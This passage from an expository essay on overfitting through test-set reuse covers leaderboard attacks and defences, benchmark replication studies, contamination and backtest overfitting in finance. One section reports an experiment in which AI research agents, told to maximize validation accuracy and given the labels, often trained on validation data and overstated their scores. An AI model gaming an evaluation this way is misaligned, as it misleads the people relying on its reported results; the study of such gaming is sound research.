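When k is much smaller than n, this is close to 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n). On new items the votes are still coin flips, so the true accuracy is 50%.

An attacker who only kept the best of the 500 labellings would inflate the score much less. The highest of 500 normal draws is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of 51.5%.

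| Random labellings submitted | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

Each score gives a tiny amount of information about the secret labels. The vote combines this information across labellings, whereas keeping only the best labelling discards nearly all of it.

Only the final submission depends on earlier answers, so a single round of feedback is enough. Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the low-scoring labellings instead of reversing them, which leaves about 250 votes and gives a score of about 55%. They prove that the attack works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1 percentage point here, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places does not prevent it. If the scores are exact, a simpler attack can recover every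 label by changing one at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, for problems with two classes, no attack can cause overfitting to grow faster than order √(k/n). They prove a smaller limit for problems with more classes.

An analyst can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used data with no signal to simulate a common way of building a classifier. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The classifier then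 predicted each label by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations.

The classifier scored over 63% on both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes would pass such a check by chance, so the analyst had selected almost exactly those. Confirming each attribute on the holdout makes the holdout unreliable for scoring the finished classifier, even though the step looks prudent.

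### Why noise and privacy help

One defence is to add random noise to every score. Suppose the organizer of the coin-flip competition adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores of random labellings differ from 50% by much less than that, so the attacker often reverses the wrong ones. This lowers the majority vote's average score from 57.1% to 51.7%. An honest entrant still learns roughly how good a submission is.

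The attacker can make up for the noise, but only with 17 times as many submissions. For noise of a fixed size, the overstatement in this attack grows as √k/n instead of √(k/n), so the holdout can withstand on the order of n² queries instead of n. In their first paper, Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result, up to logarithmic factors, for every possible analyst. Their proof uses *differential privacy*, which was invented to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

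To see why this limits overfitting, suppose the makers of the spam filter see the holdout only through such a procedure and then pick a filter. If one holdout message were replaced with a fresh one before they started, their chance of picking any particular filter would change by a factor of at most e^ε. The original message would then have no influence on their choice, so it would be new data for the filter they picked. The filter's average accuracy on the holdout is therefore at most e^ε times its average accuracy on new messages. If ε is 0.01 and the true accuracy is 50%, the average accuracy on the holdout is at most 50.5%.

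The guarantee holds whatever the makers do with the answers, so nobody needs to know how they design their filters. The ε values of successive answers add up, so ten procedures with an ε of 0.01 each have a combined ε of at most 0.1. Some experts already knew the argument about averages, but Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds with high probability. With 10,000 examples and a total ε of 0.03, the chance that the holdout overstates accuracy by 3 points or more is at most about 1 in 2,700.

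### Thresholdout

A privacy budget runs out quickly if every answer uses some of it. With 10,000 examples and a noise scale of 1 percentage point, each answer uses an ε of 0.01, so three answers use up a budget of 0.03. More careful accounting allows more answers within the same budget, but each answer still adds to the total privacy loss.

The second paper by Dwork and colleagues presents *Thresholdout*, an algorithm that spends budget only when it detects overfitting. The analyst may use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm, which has a threshold T and a budget B. For each query, it takes these steps:

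1. If the budget is zero, stop answering.
2. Calculate the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to T. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus some noise, and reduce the budget by one.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a filter has 90% accuracy in training and 88% on the holdout, the answer is 90%. The makers could have calculated that figure themselves, so they learn only that the holdout accuracy is close to it. If a filter has 95% accuracy in training and 88% on the holdout, the answer is near 88%, and the budget falls by one.

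Dwork and colleagues repeated their no-signal experiment with a threshold of 0.04. This time the reported accuracy was within 0.04 of the classifier's true accuracy. A useless attribute's training and holdout correlations rarely differ by as much as 0.04, so the algorithm usually returned the training value and the choice of attributes hardly depended on the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

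In theory, the number of queries can be exponential in n, provided that the number that overfit grows more slowly than n². But the constants are large. For 500 queries, a budget of 10 overfitting queries and a 95% chance that every answer is within 5 points, the theorem requires a holdout of about 65 million examples. Giving each query its own fresh holdout would take about 1 million in total, and Thresholdout's guarantee needs less data than that approach only beyond about 32,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used smaller settings than the proof requires, so the case for using the algorithm on a holdout of ordinary size rests on simulations. The algorithm also can't help anyone who needs to detect improvements smaller than the threshold.

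### The Ladder

A leaderboard only needs to give an accurate score for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt use this to design a simpler defence, the *Ladder*. If a new submission's loss is lower than the best loss on the board by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder publishes the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

This withholds most of the feedback that the majority-vote attack relies on. In a random sequence of 500 scores, about 7 on average beat all earlier ones, so the attacker gets useful feedback on about 7 labellings instead of 500. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard and 8,000 in reserve. An ordinary leaderboard's scores soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected for the best of the same number of random guesses.

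The proof counts possible patterns of answers, as in the calculation with 2^500. A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so a short list of improvements describes the leaderboard's whole history. With η = 0.05, 336 bits are enough to describe any history of 500 submissions, and 578 bits are enough for a million. The error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt show that no method can do better than order √((ln k)/n).

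For 10,000 labels and steps of 5 points, they prove that the error is at most about 16 points after 500 submissions and 19 points after a million. The bound for 500 submissions is disappointing, since the majority-vote attack distorts an ordinary leaderboard by only 7 points. The bound is more useful at a million submissions, because an attacker could have recovered every label from an ordinary leaderboard long before then.

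Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder did no harm there, but the test could not show much benefit because there had been little overfitting in the competition.

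Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that a randomized version of the Ladder lowers the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, the error falls from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

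### Limits on any defence

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. They assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography requires the same assumption. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order n², which nearly matches the number of queries that can already be answered by adding noise. Only algorithms whose running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes can answer exponentially many queries.

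The analyst in these proofs knows the population and wants to find out which n examples are in the sample. The queries come from *fingerprinting codes*, which were designed to trace a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. Accurate answers to about n² such queries expose one example. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst then excludes that example and starts again, so exposing nearly the whole sample takes about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman found codes that reduce this to about n². The analyst can then easily write a query for which the sample is badly unrepresentative. Encryption keeps the algorithm from working out the right answers from the wording of the queries.

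The results apply when the data have many attributes relative to the sample size n. If the number of binary attributes is of order n² or more, even unlimited computing time doesn't help. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies, which often have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

They suggest that the difficulty of preventing false discoveries in collaborative research may be inherent. That goes further than their theorem, which shows that no efficient method can answer that many queries accurately for every analyst. The proof relies on an analyst who already knows the population, and a scientist who knew it would have no need for the sample. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid the problem by answering less. Thresholdout stops after it has detected too much overfitting, and the Ladder gives no new score for submissions that fail to beat the best so far.

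### Hidden evaluations of a proxy

Developers who optimize a proxy can keep a small, expensive evaluation of the goal in reserve. They might train a language model against a reward model, for example, and collect 1,000 independent yes-or-no human judgements as a check. If they use the judgements once, to choose among 20 saved versions of the model, the choice reveals at most 3 nats of information about the judgements, and the mutual-information bound limits the average overstatement of the chosen version's score to 3.9 points. If they instead steer training with 500 answers about whether the model scored better or worse than some mark, the limit rises to 42 points, which is too loose to guarantee almost anything about the model's true score.

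Developers who keep changing the training until the model passes an evaluation are fitting the model to that evaluation, even if the data is secret and they never train on it. A hidden evaluation stays informative only while its results reveal little about it to the developers. To limit this, they can check fewer results, make the results less precise, or save some data for a single final test.

All of these methods protect the estimate of the stated metric, which may be the wrong metric. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists overfitting to benchmarks and poor transfer to the real world as separate criticisms. In the newsletter example, the holdout labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, so Thresholdout or the Ladder would accurately estimate how often the filter agrees with the annotators, but not how often it is right. The filter learned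 the mistake from the training labels alone, so hiding the holdout better would not have prevented it.

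## Why reused benchmarks show little overfitting

With 10,000 submissions, the majority-vote attack can give a worthless classifier 79% accuracy on 10,000 two-class labels. Researchers have probably tested more models than that on the most popular image benchmarks, and they design new models using earlier scores. If they overfitted as efficiently as the attack does, published scores would mean very little. Several groups have checked and found much less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

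### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and paid crowd workers to check them. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both new test sets.

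Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on one for ImageNet. Three things can contribute to such a drop: reuse may have inflated the old score, the new images may be harder, and the new sample may be unlucky. Bad luck accounts for only about 1 point at these sample sizes. The other two causes can be separated by comparing a series of models. The newest models have had the most tuning on the old test set, so if reuse caused the drop, their accuracy should fall the most.

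Improvements on the original test sets carried over to the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. The models' rankings hardly changed.

| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall (points) | Fall (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
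| Best network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| Best network | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The larger gains on the new test sets are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test can produce them without any change in overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

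accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table gives the fall for each model. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.45 for both the weakest model and the newer, best one, so there is no sign that the newer model had overfitted more. On ImageNet the fall is slightly larger for the best network than for AlexNet. The difference amounts to about 1.5 points of accuracy, and could come from some adaptive overfitting or from more varied images.

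Small choices in labelling can make a test set harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all from the same pool of photographs and all with correct labels. The versions differed in what share of crowd workers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. With average agreement of 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. This 14-point range is about as wide as the accuracy gap between the best and worst of nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

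Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives a reason to doubt this. Models that predate ImageNet show a comparable fall in score, and nobody could have tuned them to its test set. But a clean test of this would need new data from exactly the same distribution.

### Public and private leaderboards

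Kaggle keeps part of each competition's test set for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Since the public and final parts of a test set generally come from the same source, this is better evidence against a constant inflation of scores than the rebuilt image benchmarks can give. However, competitions run for a limited time and, as Blum and Hardt note, Kaggle restricts how often entrants may resubmit, so their test sets are reused less than a benchmark that thousands of researchers use for ten years.

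Some competitions do show overfitting to the public leaderboard. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which drew nearly 2,000 participants, the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private ones. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, though both can vary considerably.

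### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. In each run, they split the data afresh, trained 30 models with random hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), and picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. The difference between the two winners' test accuracies is the gain from tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

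| Benchmark | Average gain, by architecture (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

Choosing models by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy raised test accuracy by a statistically significant amount for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. This means little, because choosing by test accuracy can never give a lower test accuracy from the same 30 models, so the gain only has to be positive often enough to be significant. The size of the gain is more informative, and it was usually smaller than the variation between runs. In many runs the same model had the highest accuracy on both sets, so the gain was zero. Both methods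 ranked the architectures identically on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one adjacent pair swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it. That is reasonable only if everyone tunes on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a 44-layer residual network scored 93.61% and a VGG network scored 93.58% when both were tuned without the test set. Tuning on the test set raised the VGG network's score to 93.71%, so a paper that did this only for the VGG network would rank it above the residual network.

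The experiment also covers a mild kind of reuse, because random search ignores earlier scores and 30 settings are few. When Fregonara and colleagues tried 100 settings and larger test sets for one network, about half the runs still showed no gain. But they acknowledge that a single search cannot capture the effects that build up when many groups reuse a test set for years and publish only their successes.

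### Similar models

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) argues that models overfit little because they resemble one another. It compares 66 ImageNet classifiers, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both got it right or both got it wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently.

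When two models tend to get the same images right and wrong, an unlucky test sample lowers both scores, so chance has less effect on the difference between them. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of that difference is √((1 − agreement)/n), where agreement is the fraction of images that both get right or both get wrong and n is the number of images. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.17 points at 85% agreement and 0.28 points at 62%. This helps explain why model rankings are more stable than scores.

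Similarity between models improves the theoretical guarantee only modestly. Without using similarity, the union bound guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, are all within 1 point of the truth. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity raises this number about fourfold. For a given number of models, this would tighten the error limit by only around 5%, because the error depends on the logarithm of the number of models. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs, where agreement between models averaged about 97.5%, the number of models rose 10- to 12-fold.

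Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, 100 million models, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest. They concede that this isn't exactly true, but expect the real pattern of errors to allow even more models. Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is difficult to verify. Even 100 million is not many when researchers adapt to scores, because 27 yes-or-no answers have more than 100 million possible sequences, and each could lead to a different model.

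### Many classes

Feldman and colleagues suggest that having many possible labels limits overfitting. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000. They prove that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, if the test set is large enough.

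They also tried to overfit ImageNet deliberately. Their best attack started from a good model's predictions and, for each image, chose only between the model's two highest-ranked classes. With 5,000 queries, it inflated accuracy by about 3 points. On 50,000 two-class labels with no prior information, the majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points with the same number of queries. Researchers who aren't trying to attack the test set would presumably gain much less.

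This can't be the main explanation everywhere, because overfitting has also been small on tasks with only two classes, such as paraphrase detection in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments. Arora and Zhang find the proof's relevance to ImageNet unclear, because it relies on an unnatural distribution in which the analyst knows nothing about the labels.

### Short descriptions

The compression bound Wilson uses for neural networks counts the bits in a trained model. Arora and Zhang instead count the bits in the instructions for training it. They imagine a referee who knows everything published before the test set existed and then falls asleep like Rip van Winkle. On waking, the referee receives the training data and a description of the model. If a k-bit description is enough for the referee to reproduce the result, the same counting argument limits overfitting on n test examples to order √(k/n).

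This argument holds only if the referee knows nothing of later work. Researchers used momentum, a way of smoothing training steps, long before ImageNet, so "train with momentum 0.9" is a complete instruction. Batch normalization came later, and may have become popular partly because it improved scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet. The description therefore has to explain it in full, and the bits used to do so count toward the description's length.

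Arora and Zhang needed between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe ResNet-152, an ImageNet network with an error rate of 4.49% when allowed five guesses per image. The total depends on how they encode English and on whether the referee already knows AlexNet. With 95% probability, the true error rate is at most 7.4% using the shortest description, or 9.5% using the longest. These bounds still allow 3 to 5 percentage points of overfitting, but a bound based on counting the network's millions of weights would be useless.

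### Research agents and 32-token instructions

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can start again with no memory of the scores it has seen. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the idea of short descriptions in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the eight tasks included predicting incomes and training image classifiers, a small language model and a reward model.

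In each task, an agent called the explorer repeatedly changed a training program and saw a validation score for each model. Whenever the explorer set a new record, a second agent summarized its strategy within a limit of 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data. One summary specified a small image classifier by its layer sizes, learning rate and a few other settings.

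The explorers' scores on the validation data stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout, so there was little overfitting. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers with an empty summary did only about as well as the explorers' first attempts, so the summaries carried useful information. On the language-modelling task, performance remained good with 16 tokens but collapsed with 8, when the summary no longer included settings such as the batch size.

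The formal guarantee from this experiment is weak. If each token can take 100,000 values, the bound for 32 tokens allows an error of about 20 points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

Their other experiment restricted what the explorer could see. They adapted Blum and Hardt's Ladder so that it returns one bit instead of a rounded score: the new model either beat the record or did not. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories that lead to the jth record in T submissions is at most

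N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

The number of possible histories, N, replaces the number of candidates in the union bound. For the seventh record in 50 submissions, N is about 14 million, and with 5,000 validation examples the bound puts the score within 4.7 points of its true value. Exact scores would allow so many more histories that the same argument could only guarantee that the score is within about 21 points.

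On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those that saw full scores on the holdout. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks gave error limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout were 0 to 1.9 points. The explorers seem to have been choosing between strategies that differed widely, so they had little use for the decimal places that an attack would rely on.

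Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximize validation accuracy above all else, gave them the validation examples and labels, and in some tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 validation set shrank from 5,000 images to 200. The explorers often trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

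For each of these 38 records, reproducers with summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorers. They also failed for 6 of the other 64. The short-summary test therefore detected every case of severe overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

This test was easier than it sounds because the reproducers had no validation data, so they were bound to lose any advantage that came from training on it. Subtle overfitting through scores alone would be harder to detect, and the experiment did not produce any. Bertran and colleagues say they were not trying to model every subtle form of overuse.

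Using a current language model as the reproducer is also a problem because, unlike the sleeping referee that Arora and Zhang had in mind, it has read years of research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It can understand "batch normalization" in a few tokens because it already knows the technique, and the field gained that knowledge through many looks at the test set. If the field has fitted its methods to the CIFAR-10 test images, the holdouts cannot reveal it either, because Bertran and colleagues made them by splitting the standard evaluation sets in half, and the methods would be fitted to both halves.

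### Errors that a fresh test set repeats

All these studies concern selection on sampling noise, which seems to have been mild. They provide little evidence about whether a benchmark measures the skill people care about, because they compare scores on data from the same source, or as close to it as possible. If the same annotators label a new test set, they will repeat the newsletter mistake.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of them at Kaggle, describe real cases, including a contest to find signs of extraterrestrial life in radio recordings. The organizers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so entrants could predict the labels from the timestamps without analysing the signals. If the private test files had the same flaw, public and private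 scores would still agree.

*Contamination* happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets. The explanations for low overfitting don't apply to contamination, because they all assume that information about the test set reaches the model only through scores. The seventh record under one-bit feedback can reveal at most about 24 bits, whereas a model that trains on leaked answers to 1,000 four-option questions can learn all 2,000 bits. Bertran and colleagues admit that memorized validation data would bypass both of their restrictions, though they think the agents' gradual improvement is evidence against memorization.

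Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. They want to replace fixed benchmarks with a continuing series of new competitions. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, would benefit from that change, but the advice follows from the problem of leakage.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. Some companies tested several private versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high. This selection on noise is still mild, but it can decide the order of models that are nearly tied at the top.

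A benchmark's scoring can be wrong even if nobody overfits to it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, with automated tests to check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other problems, since models usually pass those, but 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, enough to hide real differences between the best models. On these problems, a model that happens to match the tests' unstated requirements, or reproduces the original fix from its training data, can beat one that writes better code. Replacing all 500 problems with new ones would not fix this if the new tests were written in the same way.

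## Backtest overfitting in finance

Selection on noise did little harm to image benchmarks. It is a bigger problem in finance, where a researcher may test thousands of trading rules on a few years of prices.

A *backtest* simulates the profits and losses that a trading rule would have made in the past. One popular rule is to hold a stock whenever its average price over a short period, such as the last 10 days, is higher than its average over a longer one, such as the last 50. A computer can quickly backtest every pair of lengths and pick the most profitable.

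Researchers usually score a backtest by its *Sharpe ratio*. This is the average of the strategy's returns in excess of a safe asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and multiplied by √q, where q is the number of returns per year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

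A strategy's Sharpe ratio on past prices is a proxy for the goal, its Sharpe ratio on future prices. The difference between them is partly sampling error, which more data would reduce. But White (2000) points out in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* that there is typically only one history to analyse, and it grows only as time passes. Everyone who searches it sees the same lucky and unlucky days, so in practice they are all optimizing a fixed proxy. Reusing one dataset to choose or test models is called *data snooping*.

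### The best of N worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good a backtest luck alone can produce. If a strategy's returns are independent and normally distributed, its measured Sharpe ratio over y years is roughly normal around the true value SR, with variance

(1 + SR²/(2q)) / y

For a worthless strategy, SR is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years of data. The number of returns per year drops out, so measuring returns hourly instead of daily would not make the estimate more precise.

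Now suppose a researcher tests N independent worthless strategies. After dividing each measured Sharpe ratio by 1/√y, the scores are N draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all of them are below x is Φ(x)^N. For large N, this is close to a Gumbel distribution, the standard limit for the largest of many such draws, with location a and scale b:

a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)) − a

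On average, one of the N scores exceeds a. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is a + γb, where γ is about 0.577, so

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (a + γb) / √y

Solving for y gives the *minimum backtest length*, the number of years at which the expected best falls to a chosen level:

| Independent trials | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Years needed to lower it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
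| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations, or finding a worthless strategy with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1 is "almost guaranteed". Their formula does give 5.0 years for 45 trials, but it uses the expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy. With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies reaches 1 only about 44% of the time, and it would take about 235 trials to make this 95% likely. That 44% risk is still far too high for an investor, and cutting it to 5% with 45 trials would take 9.3 years of data.

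Real trials are rarely independent. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices from a random walk and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. The best of only about 100 independent trials would be expected to match that ratio. The 8,800 versions did no better because many of them held nearly the same positions.

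They also make a stronger claim, that a good overfitted backtest predicts future losses. In their simulation of independent returns, the chosen strategy earned nothing on average afterwards. Losses appeared when they adjusted each simulated strategy's returns to average zero over the whole period, so a good first half had to be followed by a bad second half. Losses also appeared when cumulative profits tended to drift back to a long-run level. Some markets may behave like this, but selection on noise alone does not cause later losses. An investor in a worthless strategy can still lose money through trading costs, and may borrow too much because the backtest looked good.

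### Correcting for the search

White's *reality check* tests whether the best rule found really beats a benchmark, such as holding cash. It requires the daily returns of every rule tried:

1. Calculate each rule's average daily gain over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every rule.
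3. Calculate each rule's average gain in the artificial history, subtract its average in the real one, and note the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest difference is at least as big as the real largest gain.

The subtraction makes every rule worthless on average, so step 3 shows the performance that luck alone can produce. Using the same days for every rule preserves the similarities between rules, which the union bound ignores. White tried 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 758 days. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when tested alone, which some researchers would call borderline. The reality check raised it to 0.367. The union bound would have multiplied 0.107 by 3,654, giving a limit of about 391, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed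 1.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for returns that are not normally distributed. The user estimates the number of independent trials and the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. Multiplying that standard deviation by a + γb gives SR₀, the best Sharpe ratio that luck would produce on average. Then

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4) )

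where SR is now the measured ratio, T is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Both Sharpe ratios are per period here, not annual. Strategies with many small gains and a few large losses have negative skewness, which makes a high Sharpe ratio less convincing.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns, and is the best of 45 trials whose Sharpe ratios vary no more than they would by chance. SR₀, the highest Sharpe ratio expected from that many trials if none had any skill, is 1.0 a year, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 87%. Without the correction for multiple trials, it would be over 99.9%.

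*Backtesting and Validation*, a set of course notes, misleads students by teaching them to interpret this number as a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill". The probability of skill also depends on what share of the strategies people try have any skill, which the formula leaves out. The number isn't an ordinary p-value for the search either. The best of 45 worthless strategies would reach 1.5 only 1.8% of the time, so requiring a deflated ratio of 95% is a much stricter test than the usual 5% one.

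A third correction checks the selection procedure itself. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues arrange the returns of all N trials in a table, with a row for each date and a column for each strategy, and then:

1. Cut the table into an even number of blocks of consecutive dates, such as 16.
2. Choose half the blocks as the training set and use the rest as the test set.
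3. Find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the training set and note its rank in the test set.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 (the paper misprints this as 12,780).

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which the strategy that did best in the training set ranks below the median in the test set. If all the strategies are worthless, it should be about one half. For the monthly rule on a random walk, it was 55%. When the researchers added a real monthly effect to prices, it fell to 13%.

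Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability is above 5%, but that rule would have rejected the real monthly effect too. A high value can also mean that all the strategies are good and about equally so, in which case the choice between them hardly matters. The method can't detect trials that the researcher left out, unrealistic trading costs, or a change in the market after the data ends. Searching for the strategy with the lowest probability of overfitting would also turn the measure into another proxy to overfit. Bailey and colleagues warn against this search and quote Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law.

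Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the years they set aside as a holdout, and that knowledge can influence which strategies they choose. One pair of researchers avoided this by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on new data six months later. The test was weak, however, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over six months is 1.4, so a good strategy could easily look worthless.

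### Trading rules and published factors

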